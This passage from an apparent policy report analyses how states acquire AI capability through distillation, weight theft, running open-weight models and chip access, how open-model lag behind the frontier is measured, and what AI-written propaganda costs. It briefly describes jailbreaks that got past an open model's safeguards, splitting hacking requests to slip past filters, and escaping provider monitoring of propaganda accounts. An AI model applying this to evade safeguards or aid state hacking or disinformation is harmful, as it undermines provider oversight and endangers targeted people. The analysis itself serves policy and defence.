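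Proxy networks hide a customer's location, and fraudulent accounts hide its identity. Both would leave traces in a provider's logs, such as thousands of accounts sending similar questions in the same pattern. An allegation of this kind can therefore be well supported, but the providers hold the evidence and outsiders can't easily check it. The committees relied partly on classified briefings and on talks with American AI developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. The committees also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere by name, but these firms could explain only why Americans use Chinese models, not how Chinese developers made them. The Chinese company Z.ai did not answer when Axios asked about GLM-5.2.

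Some large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much it contributed is far less clear. DeepSeek also developed new methods, which American laboratories could study and copy, and it improved V3's reasoning by distilling its own R1. If Epoch is right that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, it helped Chinese developers substantially, but they still had to do most of the work.

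To the extent that the accusations are true, open-weight models are partly a product of hosted ones. One developer sells access to a strong hosted model, another trains its own model on the answers, and a few months later a state can download the result. If the first developer bans the accounts used to collect those answers, or offers its best model only to selected customers, the next open-weight model will probably be somewhat weaker. Safeguards on hosted models can therefore slow down a state even if it never uses those models.

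A state that distils a model by itself has to open accounts, but it takes a smaller risk than one that uses a hosted model in its operations. It can ask for ordinary programming solutions without mentioning a target. If the provider bans it halfway through, it keeps the answers it already has.

### Stealing the weights

A successful theft gives a state the hosted model itself, perhaps even one that the developer has not released. Theft is the only way for a country without a leading AI industry to get a private model at the present frontier. RAND pointed out in its work on securing model weights that the thief also benefits from everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing.

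RAND's ranking of attackers has a matching ranking of defences, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, a security company, co-wrote the work. RAND and Irregular identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They then defined five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 is meant to keep out organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and only level 5 is meant to keep out a state that has made the developer a top priority.

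No laboratory publishes its security level. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from the nonprofit Far.ai, guessed that most frontier laboratories had roughly finished level 2 and were working on level 3, while a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on level 4. If so, criminals and resentful employees would be a serious problem, and a determined operation by China or Russia would probably succeed. This is one person's undated guess, and security may have improved since. It is also better evidence about the defences than about whether anyone has stolen anything.

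The weights of a large model are awkward to steal because of their size. Kimi K3, for comparison, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A thief could copy that much in three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but an alert security team should notice the transfer. At a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take two weeks, and the thief would have to avoid detection throughout.

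The thief would also need software to run the model. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, had to redesign how it stores earlier parts of a conversation (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). They had the model's documentation and some of Moonshot's code to work from. A state that stole only a closed model's weights would have to work out the design itself, so it would be better off stealing the code too. The state also wouldn't get the developer's later improvements, and the developer might release a better model a few months after the theft.

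Few states could steal a model. The United States, China and Russia almost certainly have the skill. North Korea has robbed well-defended cryptocurrency exchanges, which is some evidence that it might manage too, though stealing cryptocurrency requires moving far less data than stealing a model. Theft is hardly realistic for a country like Ethiopia.

### Running a model that somebody has published

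A state that downloads an open-weight model needs enough memory to hold it:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Z.ai publishes two versions of GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters. One stores each parameter in two bytes, and the other stores it less precisely in one (*GLM-5*, 2026). The one-byte version's weights need about 750 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 375 for working memory, mostly the model's record of the text it has read so far. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* confirms that the one-byte version fits on one such server. The two-byte version would need more than one.

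A third party has also compressed most of GLM-5.2 to half a byte per parameter. This shrinks the compressed part from 755 to 368 gigabytes with no measurable loss of quality, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*. The freed space lets the same server handle texts of a million tokens, about twice the limit for the one-byte version.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes if each were stored in half a byte. Lambda, a cloud company that installed the model, found that the published files take up about 1.56 terabytes. The files are larger because Moonshot stores only the "routed experts" in this compact format, as Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* shows. These are blocks of parameters, of which the model uses a few for each token, and they make up most of its size.

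Eight B200 chips have 1,440 gigabytes in total, just short of the memory the model needs. vLLM recommends 16 of them, or a single server with eight of the larger B300s, on which the model "can barely fit". NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes a set-up with 32 of the older H200 chips, which would cost about $1 million at early-2025 prices. The B300 server is cheaper, with a US list price of around $550,000 in April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

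Renting chips is cheaper at first than buying them, but it gives up some secrecy. *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, by Ayoub, Fama and colleagues, bases its cost estimates on a price of $2.71 per chip-hour. Eight H200s would cost about $190,000 a year at that price. Spheron (2026), a cloud provider, charged about twice as much for chips on demand at the end of October. Eight B300s for Kimi K3 would cost about $210,000 a year at the retail price of $3 per chip-hour in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026).

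What a state gets for this money depends on the work. Lambda ran GLM-5.2 on eight B200s and had it answer 32 requests at once, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. In two tests, the server produced between 1,264 and 1,454 tokens a second. That is over 100 million tokens a day, enough for more than 100,000 short news articles. The server could write the 10,000 articles in the first section's propaganda example in a little over two hours. It could also serve about 200 staff if each sent a request of the size Lambda tested every five minutes.

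Hacking agents would fill the same hardware much faster. An agent works through a task in many steps, and at every step the model needs the record of what the agent has done so far. Ayoub and colleagues analysed 219 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that the median request from a main agent contained 195,000 tokens. A server with eight H200s can hold between 598,000 and 1.77 million tokens of such records, depending on its configuration, which is enough for three to nine agents of median size at once. The server can handle more agents if they take turns, because agents pause while their tools run and the server can move their records to cheaper memory while they wait.

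A larger installation of 64 H200s handled 128 requests at once in the same tests. Renting it would cost about $1.5 million a year at $2.71 per chip-hour. Most propaganda offices could manage with one server, but a hacking service that wanted a hundred agents working all day would need a small data centre. The tests used coding agents, and hacking agents may need shorter or longer records, but this difference in scale is probably real.

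Some tasks don't need a server. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a South Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in real work. The finding is more than a year old, and it mostly concerns answering questions, not long tasks with tools. Still, a contractor with a gaming computer could privately run a model nearly as good as one of the world's best from a year earlier.

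### Chip controls and the three kinds of state

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea make lawful purchases even harder. These controls hinder training a model much more than running one, because a state can hide eight chips far more easily than 100,000.

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that export controls and slow domestic chip production would probably stop Chinese developers from closing much of the gap with American ones over the next two to three years, although smuggling and foreign cloud services partly offset these limits. But a Reuters review found that dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy Nvidia H200 chips. A state-run institute in Hefei invited bids for a server with eight of them, which is what GLM-5.2 needs to run. vLLM also lists the H20, which Nvidia designed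 for China under the export rules, as sufficient for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's documentation covers Huawei's Ascend chips.

A crackdown on smuggling raised the price of a B300 server in China to about $1 million, nearly double the American list price, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* and by The Next Web. An extra $450,000 per server would hurt a provincial contractor but hardly a national intelligence service.

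The table gives a judgement of which routes each kind of state could use at the end of 2026. The entries on theft are the least certain.

| Route | United States and China | Russia, Iran and North Korea | States with few chips and skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model of 2024 quality | Yes | Russia yes, Iran perhaps, North Korea doubtful | Only with foreign help |
| Train a model at the 2026 frontier | United States yes, China some months behind | No | No |
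| Distil a hosted model | Yes | Yes, most easily from an open-weight base | Unlikely |
| Steal a hosted model's weights | Probably, as a top priority | Russia probably, the others perhaps | No |
| Run a published model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the largest ones are a burden |

The substitutes view holds up well for the United States and China. China would lose little if its companies stopped publishing weights, as long as they kept building the models. Chip controls matter because they limit how good the best Chinese model is, whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

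The view is much weaker for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Without open releases, they would probably have only what they could train themselves, something like the hosted models of 2024, unless they managed to steal a better one. With open releases, they can run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which are months rather than years behind the frontier. Chip controls don't change this much, since each state could plausibly get a few servers through smugglers or front companies. But the controls do limit how many agents each state can run at once, which could matter a good deal for hacking.

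The next open-weight release helps states much less than open release as a whole does, since Iran can already get GLM-5.2 if it wants it. The argument that "states can run a local model anyway" is right about the next release only because of all the earlier ones.

States with few chips and few skilled staff depend most on open weights for a private model, but they are often the least able to use them. Such a government can afford a gaming computer, and usually a server, and can hire a foreign contractor to set it up. Without open weights, it would have to use a hosted service or buy finished tools from abroad, as Ethiopia did with spyware. Export controls on chips hardly affect it unless it is under sanctions, because one server is a small order and many of these countries can buy one legally.

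## How near-frontier capability is defined and measured

How close an open-weight model is to the frontier depends on the task and on how someone measures the distance. Researchers and lawmakers use four main definitions of closeness:

- *Lag* is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.
- *Score gap* is the difference in test scores between the best open-weight model and the best closed one on the same date.
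- *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model.
- *A named task* is something dangerous that a model either can or can't do, such as building a working exploit without human help.

In nearly all published measurements, the frontier means the best closed models that developers have released, even if only to selected customers, because outsiders can't test unreleased models.

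GLM-5.2 had a short lag behind hosted models but a large score gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several hard benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, the highest of any open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, however, Claude Fable 5 led the index with a score of 60. A state that needed only the abilities of GPT-5.4 had therefore waited just over three months for a comparable model it could run privately, but it could not download a model with the abilities of Claude Fable 5.

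The speed of the frontier connects these two definitions:

lag in months ≈ score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per month

The best score by a closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it then reached 174 in November, a rise of about 2.2 points a month. A gap of 8 points equals a lag of about seven months at the slower pace and less than four at the faster one, so the lag can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. This comparison is rough because Epoch's scores for old models shift as it adds new results (OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147 between October 2025 and May 2026).

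Training compute can give a very different answer from test scores. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a hosted model from July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4, with about a ninetieth of the computation. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Compute does have the advantage that a developer knows it before anyone tests the model.

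Defining near-frontier capability by a named task is closer to what people worry about. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports their finding. By this definition, open-weight models were about five months behind. However, a yes-or-no test may count a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts the same as one that almost never fails.

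Task length measures capability on a continuous scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2025, this length was about an hour for Moonshot's Kimi K2, roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier. At an 80% success rate, it was only about 15 minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to an agency that needs the model to work reliably.

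### Item response theory

Average test scores are a fair comparison only if every model took the same tests. But old tests are trivial for new models, and nobody runs every new test on every old model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, addresses this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the simplest version. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models. Its formula is:

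p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so a computer estimates them from the models' successes and failures. It starts with a guess for each ability and difficulty, calculates how likely the actual results would be, and adjusts the guesses until those results are as likely as possible.

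CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4. A model 400 points behind has odds of 0.4 and solves the same task about 29% of the time (0.4 ÷ 1.4). A model 200 points behind has odds of about 1.26, which is 4 divided by the square root of ten, and solves it about 56% of the time.

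Suppose model A solves 90% of an easy test and model B solves 50% of a hard one. Their scores alone don't show which is better, but both can be compared with a third model, C, which solved 95% of the easy test and 20% of the hard one. On the easy test, C's odds of solving a task (19 to 1) are 2.1 times A's (9 to 1). On the hard test, B's odds (1 to 1) are four times C's (1 to 4). B's odds on any given task should therefore be about 8.4 times A's, which puts B about 370 points ahead despite its lower score. This assumes that the tasks within each test are equally hard. The full method gives each task its own difficulty, and CAISI applied it to 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall comparison.

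The same gap in ability matters much more on some tasks than on others:

| Leader's success rate | 200 points behind | 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 80% | 56% | 29% |
| 20% | 7% | 2% |

Writing a short news article probably belongs in the top row for any recent model, so a propaganda office would hardly notice a gap of 400 points. A hacking unit would notice it on hard targets and on long chains of easy steps. If an attack has ten steps and a single failure ends it, a model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes the attack about 90% of the time, while a model that completes each step about 91% of the time finishes it about 38% of the time.

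Repeated attempts, by contrast, can narrow the gap between models. If the weaker model succeeds 29% of the time and can try five times, it has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, which matches the leader's chance in a single attempt. A state that runs a model on its own machines can make many attempts when it is looking for flaws in a copy of some software, but against a live network, each failure may alert the defenders. The 81% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, and a model may well fail five times for the same reason.

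### What the measurements found

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its general index to compare open and closed models since January 2023. For each score that both kinds had reached, it counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months in its headline and 3.5 months in its detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. On a given date, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of about 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap sometimes closed, as it did for a few weeks in 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

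Epoch AI's May 2026 update used a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points on the index (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

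The 5% rule makes the lag of open-weight models look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the lag grew to six months. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because Epoch changed both the method and the period, and the new figure lies within the earlier estimate's interval.

A lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best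 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. When they were released, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from July 2026, is the most detailed public study of a single open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, which ruled out mistakes by an outside host. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier. The individual results, in per cent, vary much more than these summaries suggest:

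| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits for Chrome's V8 engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
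| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

In science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored close to the best closed models, but those tests were nearly too easy to separate any of the four models. On ExploitBench it scored 21.4%, little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score. ExploitBench scores are the share of possible steps a model achieved, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choosing, so 21.4% doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 fully exploited a fifth of the flaws.

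Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its scores in *The Epoch Brief* in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 171. Barry concludes that *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Part of that lag built up after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The result roughly agrees with the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this gap has broadly held.

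The largest lags come from private benchmarks, whose questions are not available to developers. In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. These figures measure the time between the first closed model reaching a score, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later. The method's weakness is that no benchmark tests every model, so someone has to judge whether an untested model would have reached the score sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled some of them.

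The measurements differ even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By the clock method, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the choice of starting point explains part of the conflict. The rest probably comes from the choice of benchmarks.

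### Why the answers differ

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index, a little over four months behind in CAISI's hacking tests, and six months behind in CAISI's overall comparison. These results can all be accurate because they come from different tests, run in different ways.

*Contaminated benchmarks* make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in the training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on that benchmark. CAISI's software tests fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and by 36 on PortBench, a private one that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. SWE-Bench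 Verified and PortBench measure different skills, so contamination may not fully explain why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on PortBench.

Developers of closed models can benefit from contamination too. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that access could make open-weight models look further behind than they are. But Epoch AI also thinks that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, so its own estimate of the gap may be too small. For a state, results on private benchmarks are usually the better guide, since its targets' networks don't appear in any benchmark.

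*Weak elicitation* has the opposite effect. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside host, which may run the model slightly wrong. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. But it used a standard agent program and a fixed budget for each task, while a skilled state could spend months fine-tuning the model and building better tools around it. Better tools would improve a hosted model too.

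CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model such as filters that block requests about hacking. The models kept their trained refusals. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers get the filters too. A state with a normal account could therefore expect less than the 38.1% that Opus 4.8 scored on ExploitBench, while anyone with the hardware can get GLM-5.2's 21.4%, since the model doesn't refuse such work.

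Most comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. So the true frontier is probably further ahead than the published lags suggest. This matters a great deal for a state that might steal a model, but less for one choosing between a download and a hosted account, since hosted accounts don't offer unreleased models.

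*Uneven progress* is the most serious problem with measuring capability by a single number. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, against GPT-5. Kimi scored almost the same as GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%), and slightly higher in one mathematics competition. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. Item response theory in its simplest form gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, which would hide these differences. CAISI calculates a separate hacking scale partly to reduce this problem. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 found that model closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking was further behind in hacking than overall.

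### Compute thresholds in law

Laws mostly define advanced models by training compute, because developers can calculate it and courts can understand it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

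Legal thresholds for training compute are a poor guide to which open-weight models are near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the European threshold. It scored 128 on Epoch's general capability index. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 20 points higher with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, is only 3% below it, so a small error in the estimate could put the model above it. California's threshold is higher still, and even GPT-5 falls below it by Epoch's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

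Because a given level of ability takes less computation every year, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models capable enough to matter. This would be a serious problem for anyone using the thresholds to decide which downloadable models help a foreign intelligence service, but it is less of a problem for the laws, which aim mainly to decide which developers must assess and report risks.

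The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to that question. It mainly controlled exports of advanced chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the compute threshold. The reasoning is close to the idea of marginal risk, since a licence can't keep a capability from a foreign government that can already download something better.

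Under that rule, each stronger open-weight release would have left fewer closed models needing a licence. Officials applying the exemption would also have had to decide which of two models was weaker, even when the closed model was better at hacking and worse at mathematics than the open one. The exemption was never really tested, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it was rescinding the rule.

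### A definition for the question about states

The most useful definition for a state actor is specific to a task. An open-weight model is near-frontier for that task if the state, running it privately with the effort it would realistically make, gets about as good a result as it would from the best hosted model available to it.

By this definition, GLM-5.2 was near-frontier in June 2026 for answering difficult science questions and almost certainly for writing short articles. It was not near-frontier for large software projects, if PortBench is a fair sample of them. It scored 19 to 36 percentage points below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. Hosted models will do this work, so anyone who switched from those two to GLM-5.2 would get worse results on it.

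Exploit development is harder to judge because the hosted model may refuse to help. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. If state hackers could do no better, GLM-5.3 would be more useful to them than a stronger hosted model because it would comply. But state hackers can also split an attack into requests that each look harmless, or find a provider with weaker filters. The hosted model's value to them is therefore somewhere between nothing and its full capability, and benchmarks run with safeguards off measure only the upper limit.

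Like uplift, nearness in this sense varies by task and by state, which makes the definition awkward to use in headlines and legislation. Applying it also requires information that outsiders seldom have, such as how well an intelligence service can get round a provider's filters. Lag in months is easier to measure, and defenders can still use it to estimate how long they have before a capability they see in a closed model becomes available for download.

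Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, expects that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The forecast doesn't depend much on which measurement of the lag is right. Counting from December 2026, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put open-weight models at that level between April and July 2027, and the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks would put them there between August and October.

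How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on whether developers keep publishing their best models. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, already offers some of its stronger ones, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a hosted service. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the lag would start to grow even if Chinese models kept improving at the same pace.

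## How far older models lower the cost of disinformation

Language models from 2020 to 2023 already provide most of the savings that any model can offer a state that wants fake news articles or social media posts in English. Newer models produce fewer drafts that a person has to throw away, but even GPT-3, a hosted model that OpenAI announced in 2020, wrote usable propaganda most of the time. The evidence for this is good for short text that people only read, but much weaker for conversations, software agents that run whole accounts, video, and languages with few speakers.

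### The cost of a usable post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what an influence operation (a covert campaign to sway opinion, often with fake outlets or accounts) pays for its text. Without AI, the cost of a post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser drew on job advertisements and press reports about two Russian organizations, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, whose writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost over those ranges is $0.44 a post.

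With a language model, the same person reads drafts and keeps the good ones:

cost per usable post = (w ÷ αL + c) ÷ p

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster the person can check a draft than write a post, c is the price of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Musser put c between $0.0006 and $0.024, so wages make up most of the cost even with AI. α was the hardest to estimate, and Musser assumed a range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who work with AI suggestions. He then calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain values.

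To illustrate the formula with a simplified case, suppose a writer costs $2 per post, checking a machine draft costs $0.40, and running the model costs nothing.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Saving per post |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.00 | none (break-even) |
| 25% | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 75% | $0.53 | $1.47 |
| 100% | $0.40 | $1.60 |

A model that gets three out of four drafts right saves 92% as much money as a perfect model would. The perfect model would save only another 13 cents, because somebody would still have to read every draft.

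Musser's own results follow the same pattern. On average, a model starts to save money when 25% of its drafts are usable, though the threshold could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. At 75%, an operation that publishes 10 million posts saves about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, though the saving could be anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The largest saving Musser reports for a highly reliable model is 70%. Ten million posts is realistic for a few governments. Using files Twitter published on state-linked networks it had removed by the end of 2021, Musser estimated about 17 million posts each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, 15 million for Turkey and 5 million for Russia.

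Using a hosted model adds a possible cost, because the provider may ban the account. Musser assumed a worker would need half an hour to two hours to recover from each ban. If 75% of the hosted model's drafts are usable and the only alternative is to write everything by hand, the provider would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make the propagandist give up on the model. At its most effective, monitoring could cost an operation of 10 million posts up to $3.5 million, depending on how good the model is.

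An open model greatly limits the cost that monitoring can impose. If the propagandist has access to one that is 90% as reliable as the hosted model, it will switch once the provider catches 0.2% of its drafts, so monitoring can cost it no more than about $250,000. (Elsewhere Musser gives $740,000 for a hosted model that is right 75% of the time and an open one that is right 70% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly $100,000 given by the paper's own formula.) This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the access view, since it puts a dollar figure on what states gain by escaping a provider's controls. But any adequate open model provides that gain, and propagandists already had some in 2023.

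States have little reason to train a model just for propaganda. Musser imagined a government choosing between fine-tuning an open model for $600, which would make 85% of its drafts usable, and training a flawless model from scratch for $4.6 million. Training from scratch would save money only if the government planned to publish more than about 410 million posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and no single office would recover the cost. The government would also have to bet that nobody would publish a better open model in the meantime.

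The model has obvious gaps. It uses Russian wages, and it relies on evidence about checking computer code, which may be nothing like checking propaganda. Musser also doubts that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. For example, a government department whose budget depends on its headcount may not want to save labour.

### What readers make of it

Cheap disinformation is useful only if it persuades people. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia. One claimed, for example, that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new versions of each. In December 2021 they surveyed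 8,221 American adults.

| What people read on the topic | Share who agreed with its main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 without any human help came within four points of the professionals. After a person removed the two failures, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The last row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers picked the best articles based on readers' responses. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were best or pay for a survey.

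Sixteen of the 18 unedited articles (89%) made the intended point. In the illustration above, that success rate would bring the cost of a post down to $0.45, only five cents more than with a perfect model. Making the intended point is a low bar for "usable", and 18 articles is a small sample, but the technology was also very old by current standards. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an earlier experiment by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues that had similar results with shorter texts. Its 697 participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, and they were slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them.

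GPT-3 was a hosted model, so these results don't show what a state could do with a model it had downloaded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested open-weight models in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, such as affirmative action and veterans' healthcare, and showed them to people in a survey of 25,982 adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

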